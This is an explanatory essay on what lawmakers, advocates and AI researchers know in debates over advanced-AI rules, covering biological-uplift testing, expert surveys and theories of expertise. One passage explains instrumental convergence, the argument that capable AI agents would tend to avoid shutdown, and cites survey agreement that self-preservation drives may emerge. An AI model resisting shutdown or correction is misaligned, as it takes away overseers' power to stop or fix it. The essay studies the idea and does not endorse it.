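# What participants in policy debates about advanced AI need to know

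## What kinds of knowledge does a policy claim about advanced AI rest on?

Policy debates about advanced AI concern the large general-purpose models built by companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They cover who may release these models, what tests must come first, and who is responsible for any harm. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable models to evaluate the models' "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society at large. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the Act as the first binding attempt anywhere to manage such risks without holding back innovation.

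The United States has moved more slowly. No federal law required developers to evaluate a model's risks before release when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its proposal for one, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. Senators were negotiating a bill that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan House draft, covered in June by Insurance Journal (2026), would bar the states from requiring tests before release but leave them free to regulate how people use AI.

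Advocates, technologists and domain practitioners do most of the arguing over rules for advanced AI. Advocates argue for an AI policy on behalf of a campaign, think tank, company or cause. Technologists build or study AI systems. Domain practitioners work in fields that AI affects or that AI policy borrows from, such as virology, network defence or weapons inspection.

One person can fill two of these roles. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) told US senators that he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a post at an institute for AI and physics, and president of the Future of Life Institute. Stephen Turner spent about fifteen years in and around biodefence, much of it on government work, before joining a school of data science. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews the gap between AI models' biology scores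 and real danger, which is a practitioner's question about a technologist's measurements. Companies can also fill two roles. Anthropic builds models and has reportedly put a draft bill before US lawmakers.

Lawmakers and officials have to judge among all these people. Jay Obernolte, one of the two sponsors of the House draft, said its purpose was to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public". That leaves open how Congress should weigh an expert against a stakeholder, or what to do when one person is both.

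### One rule, five claims

A simple-sounding rule might require a developer to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's proposal contains a broader version, with independent testers. Anyone who supports the rule is relying on at least five claims.

1. Models can give, or soon will give, help that would matter to someone making a biological weapon.
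2. A novice could turn that help into results in a laboratory.
3. Somebody would try.
4. An agency could enforce the testing and act on what it showed.
5. The risk without the rule is more than society ought to accept.

An opponent can reject any one of these and grant the rest, so two opponents of the same rule may have nothing in common. The usual equation for this kind of risk makes the split easier to see. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

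Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm from a success. What models and novices can do bears mainly on P. Who would try is N. Enforcement and acceptability do not appear in the equation at all.

Technologists know most about what a model can do, but they rely heavily on biologists to find out. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested OpenAI's model on several sets of hard biology questions and had its virologists question the model by hand. OpenAI advised on how to get the best performance out of the model. On one test of practical virology, an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off scored about 61% on the questions it answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

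METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The test covered only questions, and it remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work.

*Uplift* is how much access to an AI system improves what a person can do, compared with other tools, usually an ordinary internet search. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and that people pass on through practice and contact, such as a steady hand with a pipette or a sense that a culture looks wrong. A model may give a novice who lacks tacit knowledge large uplift on written tasks but little in the laboratory. Measurements so far show this difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports large gains on computer-based tasks, while *Measuring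 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory tasks.

Laboratory scientists are the people to ask how much tacit knowledge matters, and they disagree. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said tacit knowledge was one of the things that make uplift hard to quantify. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with SecureBio colleagues, argue that policymakers take too much comfort from it. They point out that the term covers both manual techniques that a beginner can learn in days or weeks and the diagnosis of unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn, and they say the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. An outsider can learn to discuss this dispute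 fluently, which sociologists call interactional expertise, without the ability to do the laboratory work, which they call contributory expertise.

Part of the disagreement may come from an imprecise question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and concludes that uplift is not well defined until someone specifies who the person is, what they want and what equipment they have. For a lone amateur who wants to cause a public disturbance, the right measure may be whether they finish the task at all, while for someone who wants to harm particular people, it may be how much they produce. Answers also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues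 and finds that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Bad advice therefore explained some of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill, and a virologist could not have known how quickly the advice would improve.

People who study terrorism or work in policing and intelligence, rather than virologists or AI researchers, have the relevant knowledge about who would attempt a biological attack. They are easy to leave out of a debate about AI and biology. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could change this by giving the skills to people who want to use one. The argument depends on there being some number of such people, and we can't learn that number from how good the model is at virology.

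Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate each step of one scenario, in which a lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic. The model has six parts: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Among people with a science or engineering degree but no doctorate in laboratory biology, about 0.03 in a million would try each year. Righetti then considered AI systems that helped with planning and enabled a further 10% of such graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Without new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from this source rose from 0.15% to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%). Six specialists and five superforecasters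 (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The model multiplies its parts, so a reader who thinks ten times as many people would attempt an attack gets roughly ten times the risk, even if they accept all its assumptions about biology and AI. The evidence on how many people would try is thin, since such attacks have been very rare. Righetti notes that two researchers with similar models of nuclear terrorism came to vastly different conclusions. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied much the same equation to biological risk and declined to give a number for a common safety threshold because they judged the evidence too weak.

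Claims about what an agency can enforce rest mainly on the knowledge of regulators, inspectors and lawyers, and almost as much on that of technologists. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict them and impose fines, according to the website ComplianceHub. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, found that developers keep wide discretion over how they test for biological risk. Their methods and baselines differ so much that officials struggle to compare results, and officials see little of how companies deal with new findings after release. The AI Office has sought some of the expertise it needs from outside, and SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would help build the Office's biological tests.

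The timing of a test also matters. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Between those dates, it told OpenAI that an early version with one safeguard layer off refused only about 2% of one set of hazardous requests, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the episode is decent evidence that testing before release can change a product. It worked because OpenAI cooperated. An agency facing an unwilling company would need a legal right of access, people who could run the tests, and a standard for judging the results.

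The standard for judging a model dangerous is the weak point. Anterola and colleagues compared the published danger thresholds of the three largest developers and found that they broadly agree on the lower biological one, which is roughly that a model gives real help to people with modest training. But they agree only on the wording, and Anthropic has said it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the company's threshold. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warned before the EU's rules took effect that governments were ordering evaluations that nobody yet knew how to do comprehensively and reliably. As a remedy, Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, proposes that policymakers explain what they want a rule to achieve and technical experts tell them what each way of writing it would catch.

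### How much risk is acceptable

The fifth claim is a value judgement. Even if everybody accepted Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, some would want the model held back until the figure fell. Others would point to the medical research that would be lost to a delay, and no further experiment would show either side to be wrong. Righetti thinks a model that crossed the threshold would probably warrant some targeted safeguards, but offers the estimates to inform the decision without making it.

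Laws have to set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to deal with "catastrophic" risks. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, both laws define these as risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Virology cannot establish that 50 is the right figure. In Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics of the company's draft bill say it would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Their complaint is about who chooses the threshold, so a better risk model would not answer it.

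Advocates have a sense of what the people they speak for will put up with, which the other two groups may lack. This is a kind of knowledge, though advocates have reasons to exaggerate it.

Value judgements also enter earlier, through *framing*, or how the problem is defined, which determines whose knowledge seems relevant. Righetti studied lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, so AI could improve their chances the most. A study of state weapons programmes would need different experts and might reach a different answer. Choosing a baseline involves a similar judgement. OpenAI's threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so it counts everything that AI has added since then. A company that compared its new model with its competitors' current ones could truthfully report almost no uplift.

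### Four ways to tell whether knowledge helped

Bringing more experts into a decision does not guarantee a better one, and "better" can mean several things. Four outcomes are worth keeping separate.

*Accurate predictions* are the easiest to score, because someone states a probability or a quantity in advance and it can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of the trial by Hong and colleagues with what the novices achieved.

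*Use of evidence in law* means that research findings changed what a statute or regulation contains, or how officials apply it. Citing the findings in a footnote to a committee report does not count as use.

*Agreements that can be checked and that last* depend on *verification*, which means checking that the parties keep them. The term comes from arms control, and AI researchers also use it for checks on what a developer claims about its own system.

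*Acceptance by those affected* means that the people who must live under a decision, including those who would have decided differently, see it as legitimate.

A policy claim can rest on good evidence, be specific enough to enforce, or have expert support, and still be wrong or disputed. A legislature that relied in late 2026 on the trial of mid-2025 models would be using good evidence faithfully, but it could still be wrong about the models on sale. A casualty figure in a statute gives inspectors a definite standard, but critics of Anthropic's bill find its figure offensive. Once the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk drew much closer together. People who have read the same trial and the same estimates can converge on a wrong number as easily as on a right one, so this agreement could falsely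 reassure a lawmaker.

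## What do lawmakers, advocates and AI researchers know, and what do they miss?

Few people have all the knowledge needed to write a rule for testing AI models. Researchers usually gauge how well lawmakers or AI scientists understand the subject by asking them to rate themselves. Self-ratings are simple to collect, and people who would refuse an exam may agree to fill in a form. But the answers are easy to misread, because a person can feel well informed and be wrong, or understand an idea without knowing its name.

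### AI researchers and the vocabulary of AI safety

AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To find out why, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten was a safety researcher. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm), and their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI.

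One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*. Suppose one AI system is trying to win at chess and another is trying to cut a factory's costs. Both will fail if someone switches them off, and both will probably do better with more computing power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. It matters for policy because many plans for handling a dangerous system end with someone turning it off. It is an argument rather than an observation, and a person can understand it well and still doubt that it applies to the systems companies build.

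In Field's survey, 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and about 16% knew a little. Far more respondents, 47%, knew the broader "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI systems to act on human values and interests, well or fairly well.

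For comparison, 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with a machine learning term, empirical risk minimisation, which is a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. Specialists can evidently work without knowing much of their own field's vocabulary. They may also hold an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

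The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, and that safety advocates should start by explaining the concepts.

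That may be right, since people who have never met the argument about shutdown have had less reason to worry about shutdown. But an experiment in the survey counts somewhat against this explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again, and their views barely changed, whichever text they had read. If lack of exposure were the main cause of their scepticism, the warnings should have changed their views more than the article did. The test was weak, though, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text.

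Doubt could also cause ignorance, since researchers who find extinction scenarios far-fetched have little reason to read about them. Few astronomers could define the technical terms of astrology, and few people would expect them to believe in it if they read more. AI safety has far better credentials than astrology, but in both cases a correlation between ignorance and doubt doesn't show which one causes the other.

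The pattern may instead come from the sample. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who use the terms at work and presumably chose that work because they were worried. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. In a survey this small, ten people at one extreme on both measures can account for a good part of a correlation that size. Nine in ten of the people who received the survey did not answer it, and Field accepts that those already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply.

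Even so, a witness's published AI research is poor evidence that they know the literature on AI safety, whatever they would think after reading it. The safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine learning terms. Ignorance of the vocabulary did not amount to indifference, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

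### What one worry can show

A far larger survey seems at first to contradict that last figure. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The team read 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, got 3.4%.

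An open question lets people raise concerns that a questionnaire's designer might not have listed. About 5% of researchers worried most about hype, and another 5% about the public's misunderstanding of AI. No single worry dominated, which is good evidence that the few famous scientists in the news, on either side, do not represent the whole field.

The question cannot show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher who names unemployment as the biggest worry may also think there is a one in ten chance of disaster. When 1,321 AI researchers were asked in 2023 to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters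 and hide their uncertainty. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the 3.4% any better suited to measuring probability.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the coders divided the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 12%, which would rival malicious use, the top category. The true total is probably lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. The misuse category is just as imprecise. Karanam, the survey's main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what misuse they had in mind. Some may have been thinking of biological weapons and others of students cheating.

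Survey results also depend on who replies. The UCL survey had a response rate of 7.6%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to an earlier survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that emailed surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Self-selection can have a large effect. When organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience almost the same extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

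A lawmaker could therefore hear that 3% of experts worry most about existential risk, that the typical expert puts the chance at 5%, and that an informed audience puts it at about 50%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance, within five years, of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered. But the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify. These figures don't contradict each other, because different people were answering different questions.

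AI researchers may understand the public less well than they think. According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, they tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it. Social scientists have long found this explanation inadequate. The survey also gives a reason to doubt it, because researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed over benefits. About 36% of the public in a 2023 official survey did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers surveyed. Researchers who respond to public worries by explaining the technology may therefore not be addressing what people are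 worried about.

### Lawmakers

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors told reporters they had never or rarely used AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Several hold posts that matter for AI policy, including Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law. The reporters did not draw a sample, so their count does not show how common such lawmakers are.

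In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That put AI level with experts and web searches as a source. The sample included staff and agency officials, and a senator who never uses a chatbot may well read briefings that an aide wrote with one.

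Members of Congress disagree about whether lawmakers need to use AI to oversee it. One House Democrat told the reporters that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly. Pallone replied in a statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. The analogy is reasonable, but drug regulators don't need personal experience because pharmacologists, doctors and patients tell them what a drug does. A lawmaker who doesn't use AI needs advisers of the same quality.

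Using AI teaches people something about what current products can do and how fast they change. For a rule on biological weapons tests, that helps them judge the claim about what models can do, but not the other claims behind the rule. A senator who uses AI to draft speeches is unlikely to learn much about virology. A little experience can also mislead. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI use he was familiar with was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Kaine has also read a lot about AI, but somebody who relied on that tool alone would badly underrate the technology. The Senate's own rules make this more likely. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the argument over regulation.

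Familiarity with AI does not settle policy questions either. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators. Most used AI in their legislative work, but 38% were undecided on whether government should use more of it. Asked who should regulate AI, 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose the federal government. These percentages are rough because they imply only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Still, the split follows an old American disagreement about federal power, which technical training would not resolve.

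Legislators' previous careers are another measure of their knowledge. A Rutgers University project that ended in the summer of 2025 updated a database of every state legislator with a background in science, technology or health care. Shields and Agbo Eje (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*, report that such people are scarce and that very few legislators have any background in AI. Their October 2026 announcement of the results gives no counts. Previous careers don't show what legislators learn in office or what their staff know. Representative Don Beyer, for example, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Because staff knowledge matters too, the Rutgers researchers want states to put technical knowledge into legislative offices as well as elect more scientists.

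Many local US officials say they don't know enough to make decisions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 elected county, city and township officials, about half in 2022 and half in 2023. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the two years, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. These findings are compatible, since officials can reasonably see a need for regulation without feeling ready to regulate AI themselves.

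Congress was short of expertise before the current AI debate. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, cited by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, 81% said access to nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. Aides working on AI can also lack a clear task. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides arrive saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no other direction. These aides can't tell which expert to call because nobody has yet defined the problem.

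### What participants tell regulators

Advocates are harder to survey than legislators because no register lists them, but they do leave a written record. Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the evidence each comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against a hand-marked set, and compared types of commenter.

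Businesses were the largest group and cited less than every other type of organisation. The figures below show how much each group cited as a multiple of what businesses cited, in comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
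| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*Not reliably different from businesses.

The table shows what each group cites, not how much it knows. Professional training leads university staff to cite research and trade association lawyers to cite statutes. An engineer at an AI company may know more about a model's failures than has been published, but may be unable or unwilling to cite internal work. The table also leaves out or obscures some technical evidence. A company's technical report can count as a "website", along with news stories and blog posts, and Tran and colleagues left out supplementary attachments, which sometimes included research papers. They also did not examine what each citation was for. The writer of a comment with forty references may have chosen them all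 to support a conclusion they had already reached.

Citations are still useful to officials, who can check a published study more easily than a company's assurance about its own product. The low citation rate among businesses is awkward for AI companies that call for "evidence-based" policy.

Of the citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers posted before other scientists have formally reviewed them. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the analysis adjusted for comment length and differences between individual organisations. AI moves so fast that a regulator who waited for peer review would be reading about obsolete models. But officials who rely on preprints have to judge their quality themselves, and many have no training for it. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet, and some of the rest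 were probably too recent to have done so.

About 56% of commenters also cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters, the top 5%, produced 55% of all the self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to stand out and found that they did not, yet they write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, which their own counts contradict. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, against 16% for businesses. Self-citation can be proper, since the organisation that ran a study often knows it best. But an official who reads ten submissions may take them for ten independent sources when several rely on the work of a few prolific groups.

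The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished roles that experts play when they advise on policy. An *issue advocate* narrows the choices towards a favoured policy, while an *honest broker* widens the choices or makes them clearer. A virologist who tells Congress to require tests of every new AI model before release is acting as an issue advocate. The same virologist would be acting as an honest broker by setting out several options, such as compulsory tests, liability for harm, controls on the sale of synthetic DNA or no new rule, and explaining what is known about each. Despite the names, an issue advocate need not be dishonest, and legislatures need advocates. The problem is that a listener who mistakes an advocate for a broker may assume that the option on offer is the only one compatible with the science.

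Tran and colleagues classify civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of evidence, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite little. This seems wrong, or at least unproven. A campaign group could cite court rulings, experiments and government reports in support of a single ban and still count as a broker by this measure. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies each comment endorsed, which is what separates the two roles. To settle this, someone would have to read the comments and count the policy options that each commenter treats seriously. The suggestion that roles belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors is better supported, because organisations of the same type differed so much in how often they cited their own work.

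Evidence that reaches the government may not change anything, and it may reach only one side. A study of 854 federal rules, summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that the binding text stayed the same in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Another found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with Democrats rely on a largely separate body of science from those aligned with Republicans, and only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

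### Rules written ahead of the tools

Lawmakers reveal gaps in their knowledge when they write requirements that nobody knows how to carry out. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues compared the requirements in AI laws and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. They found several kinds of mismatch, which call for different remedies.

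Companies could meet some duties that regulators could not check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A developer can count its own operations, but the Commission had no method for detecting a company that trained such a model without notifying it.

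Nobody could meet some of the other demands. In its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles without legal force, the White House promised people protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems", but no technique could reliably stop a language model from stating falsehoods. Chinese rules required providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent the spread of "negative information", though researchers kept finding ways round the safeguards on AI systems. A third sort of requirement was unclear, and better engineering would not make it clearer. The EU wanted developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness, and choosing one is partly a political decision.

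It can be reasonable to write a rule before the tools it depends on exist. The AI Act requires evaluations to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", so the standard can rise as methods improve, and a legal duty to test gives people a reason to invent tests. But this works only if the drafters know which of their requirements depend on future research.

Some of this has changed since 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had set the American testing and reporting requirements, while the EU's rules are now in force. Biological testing has come furthest, but a tool can still be of limited use to a regulator without the common method that GovAI found missing.

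Technical staff would help agencies spot such problems, but few AI specialists have gone into government. Reuel and colleagues cite American figures from 2017, when fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs did so and more than 65% joined companies. Employing engineers is not enough, either. The same paper describes the Boeing 737 crashes, in which investigators implicated flight-control software. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration had not fully understood the software, even though they specialized in aircraft, and the agency treated it as low-risk and so did not examine it more closely.

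## How much of a field must an outsider master to judge its claims?

The engineers who overlooked the danger in the Boeing software were specialists in a neighbouring subject. Most people in AI policy are usually in the same position, because nobody has time to become a virologist, a machine learning engineer and a scholar of terrorism. The best-known account of how much an outsider needs to know comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University.

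*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) begins with a dilemma. A government risks paralysis if it puts technical decisions to the widest democratic process, and public opposition if it leaves them to certified experts. Collins and Evans call the second difficulty the *problem of legitimacy*. Sociologists had studied it for decades and shown that people without degrees sometimes know things that official scientists miss. This was a good reason to let more people take part in technical decisions, but it didn't establish a limit. Collins and Evans call the question of how far participation should go the *problem of extension*.

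Two public demonstrations in 1984 show why a limit on who judges technical claims might matter. Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Later that year, two American agencies crashed a Boeing 720 carrying a kerosene designed to prevent fires, and viewers saw the aircraft burn. Specialists interpreted both events differently. The organisers of the train crash had removed the wheels from the wagon under the flask, and there was no track beyond the point of impact. Wheels or track might have damaged the flask. The aircraft had crashed harder than planned, a steel pylon had entered an engine, and much of the fuel had not burned. Collins and Evans argue that a smaller group, including experts from environmental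 and safety campaigns, should have interpreted the results. Someone watching a video of a chatbot giving alarming instructions, or refusing to, is in much the same position as those television viewers.

### Talking about a field and working in it

Collins and Evans use their experience of studying scientists to distinguish three levels of expertise. A sociologist starts with *no expertise*, which is too little to follow the scientists' discussions. *Interactional expertise* is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse what they do. *Contributory expertise* is enough to add to the field's work. These levels do not depend on formal qualifications. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, for example, had contributory expertise about grazing on radioactive land that government scientists lacked.

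Collins's own case illustrates the middle level. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the American LIGO project, about whether its four-kilometre detectors would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to about the level required, and that making the detector a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a technique the big machines would need to increase the light inside them. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, though only of a kind that hard work could remove. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, print the argument up to Barish's apparently decisive point and ask readers what Collins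 should say next. Most people who have followed a clear explanation of the physics probably can't answer.

Since 2002, Collins and Evans have tightened their definition of interactional expertise. They now say it comes from long immersion in the conversation of the people who do the work, because much of what specialists know is tacit and never written down. Taking a course, belonging to a campaign group or reading popular books does not provide it. By this standard, few of the people who speak confidently about biological risk from AI have interactional expertise in virology.

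### Imitation games

Collins and Evans tested the idea with *imitation games*, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. If the pretender has learned the group's language thoroughly, the judge should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be able to pass as people who see it. People with normal colour vision rarely hear the colour-blind discuss their experience, so they should find it much harder to pass as colour-blind. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers as saying that judges could not distinguish the colour-blind players from the others. Slides by Collins for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences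 give the results as an identification ratio, which is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of guesses. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right.

- When colour-blind people posed as people with normal vision, the ratio was 0.05. In the reverse game it was 0.33.
- People with perfect pitch can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. When they pretended to lack this ability, the ratio was 0.00. When people without it pretended to have it, the ratio was 0.73.
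- Blind people posing as sighted produced a ratio of 0.13, and sighted people posing as blind produced 0.86.

The pattern fits the theory in all three cases, though the colour-blind result is weaker than the other two because judges often failed to spot the pretenders even where the theory predicted they would succeed. The original method also had weaknesses. Some people played several roles, although the analysis treated every guess as independent, and some judges probably asked harder questions than others. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked every participant to describe how they would cross a street, either truthfully or while pretending to be blind or sighted. New judges then assessed the answers one at a time. This separate team also found evidence that immersion in a group can pass on its tacit knowledge.

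Collins then played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and another physicist in the field seven questions, and nine more physicists read the anonymous answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes a larger game held in 2015, after Collins had drifted away from the field. Markers scored each answer to eight new questions from 1 ("does not know" the subject) to 4 ("knows" it), for a maximum total of 32. The table gives the average totals.

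| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
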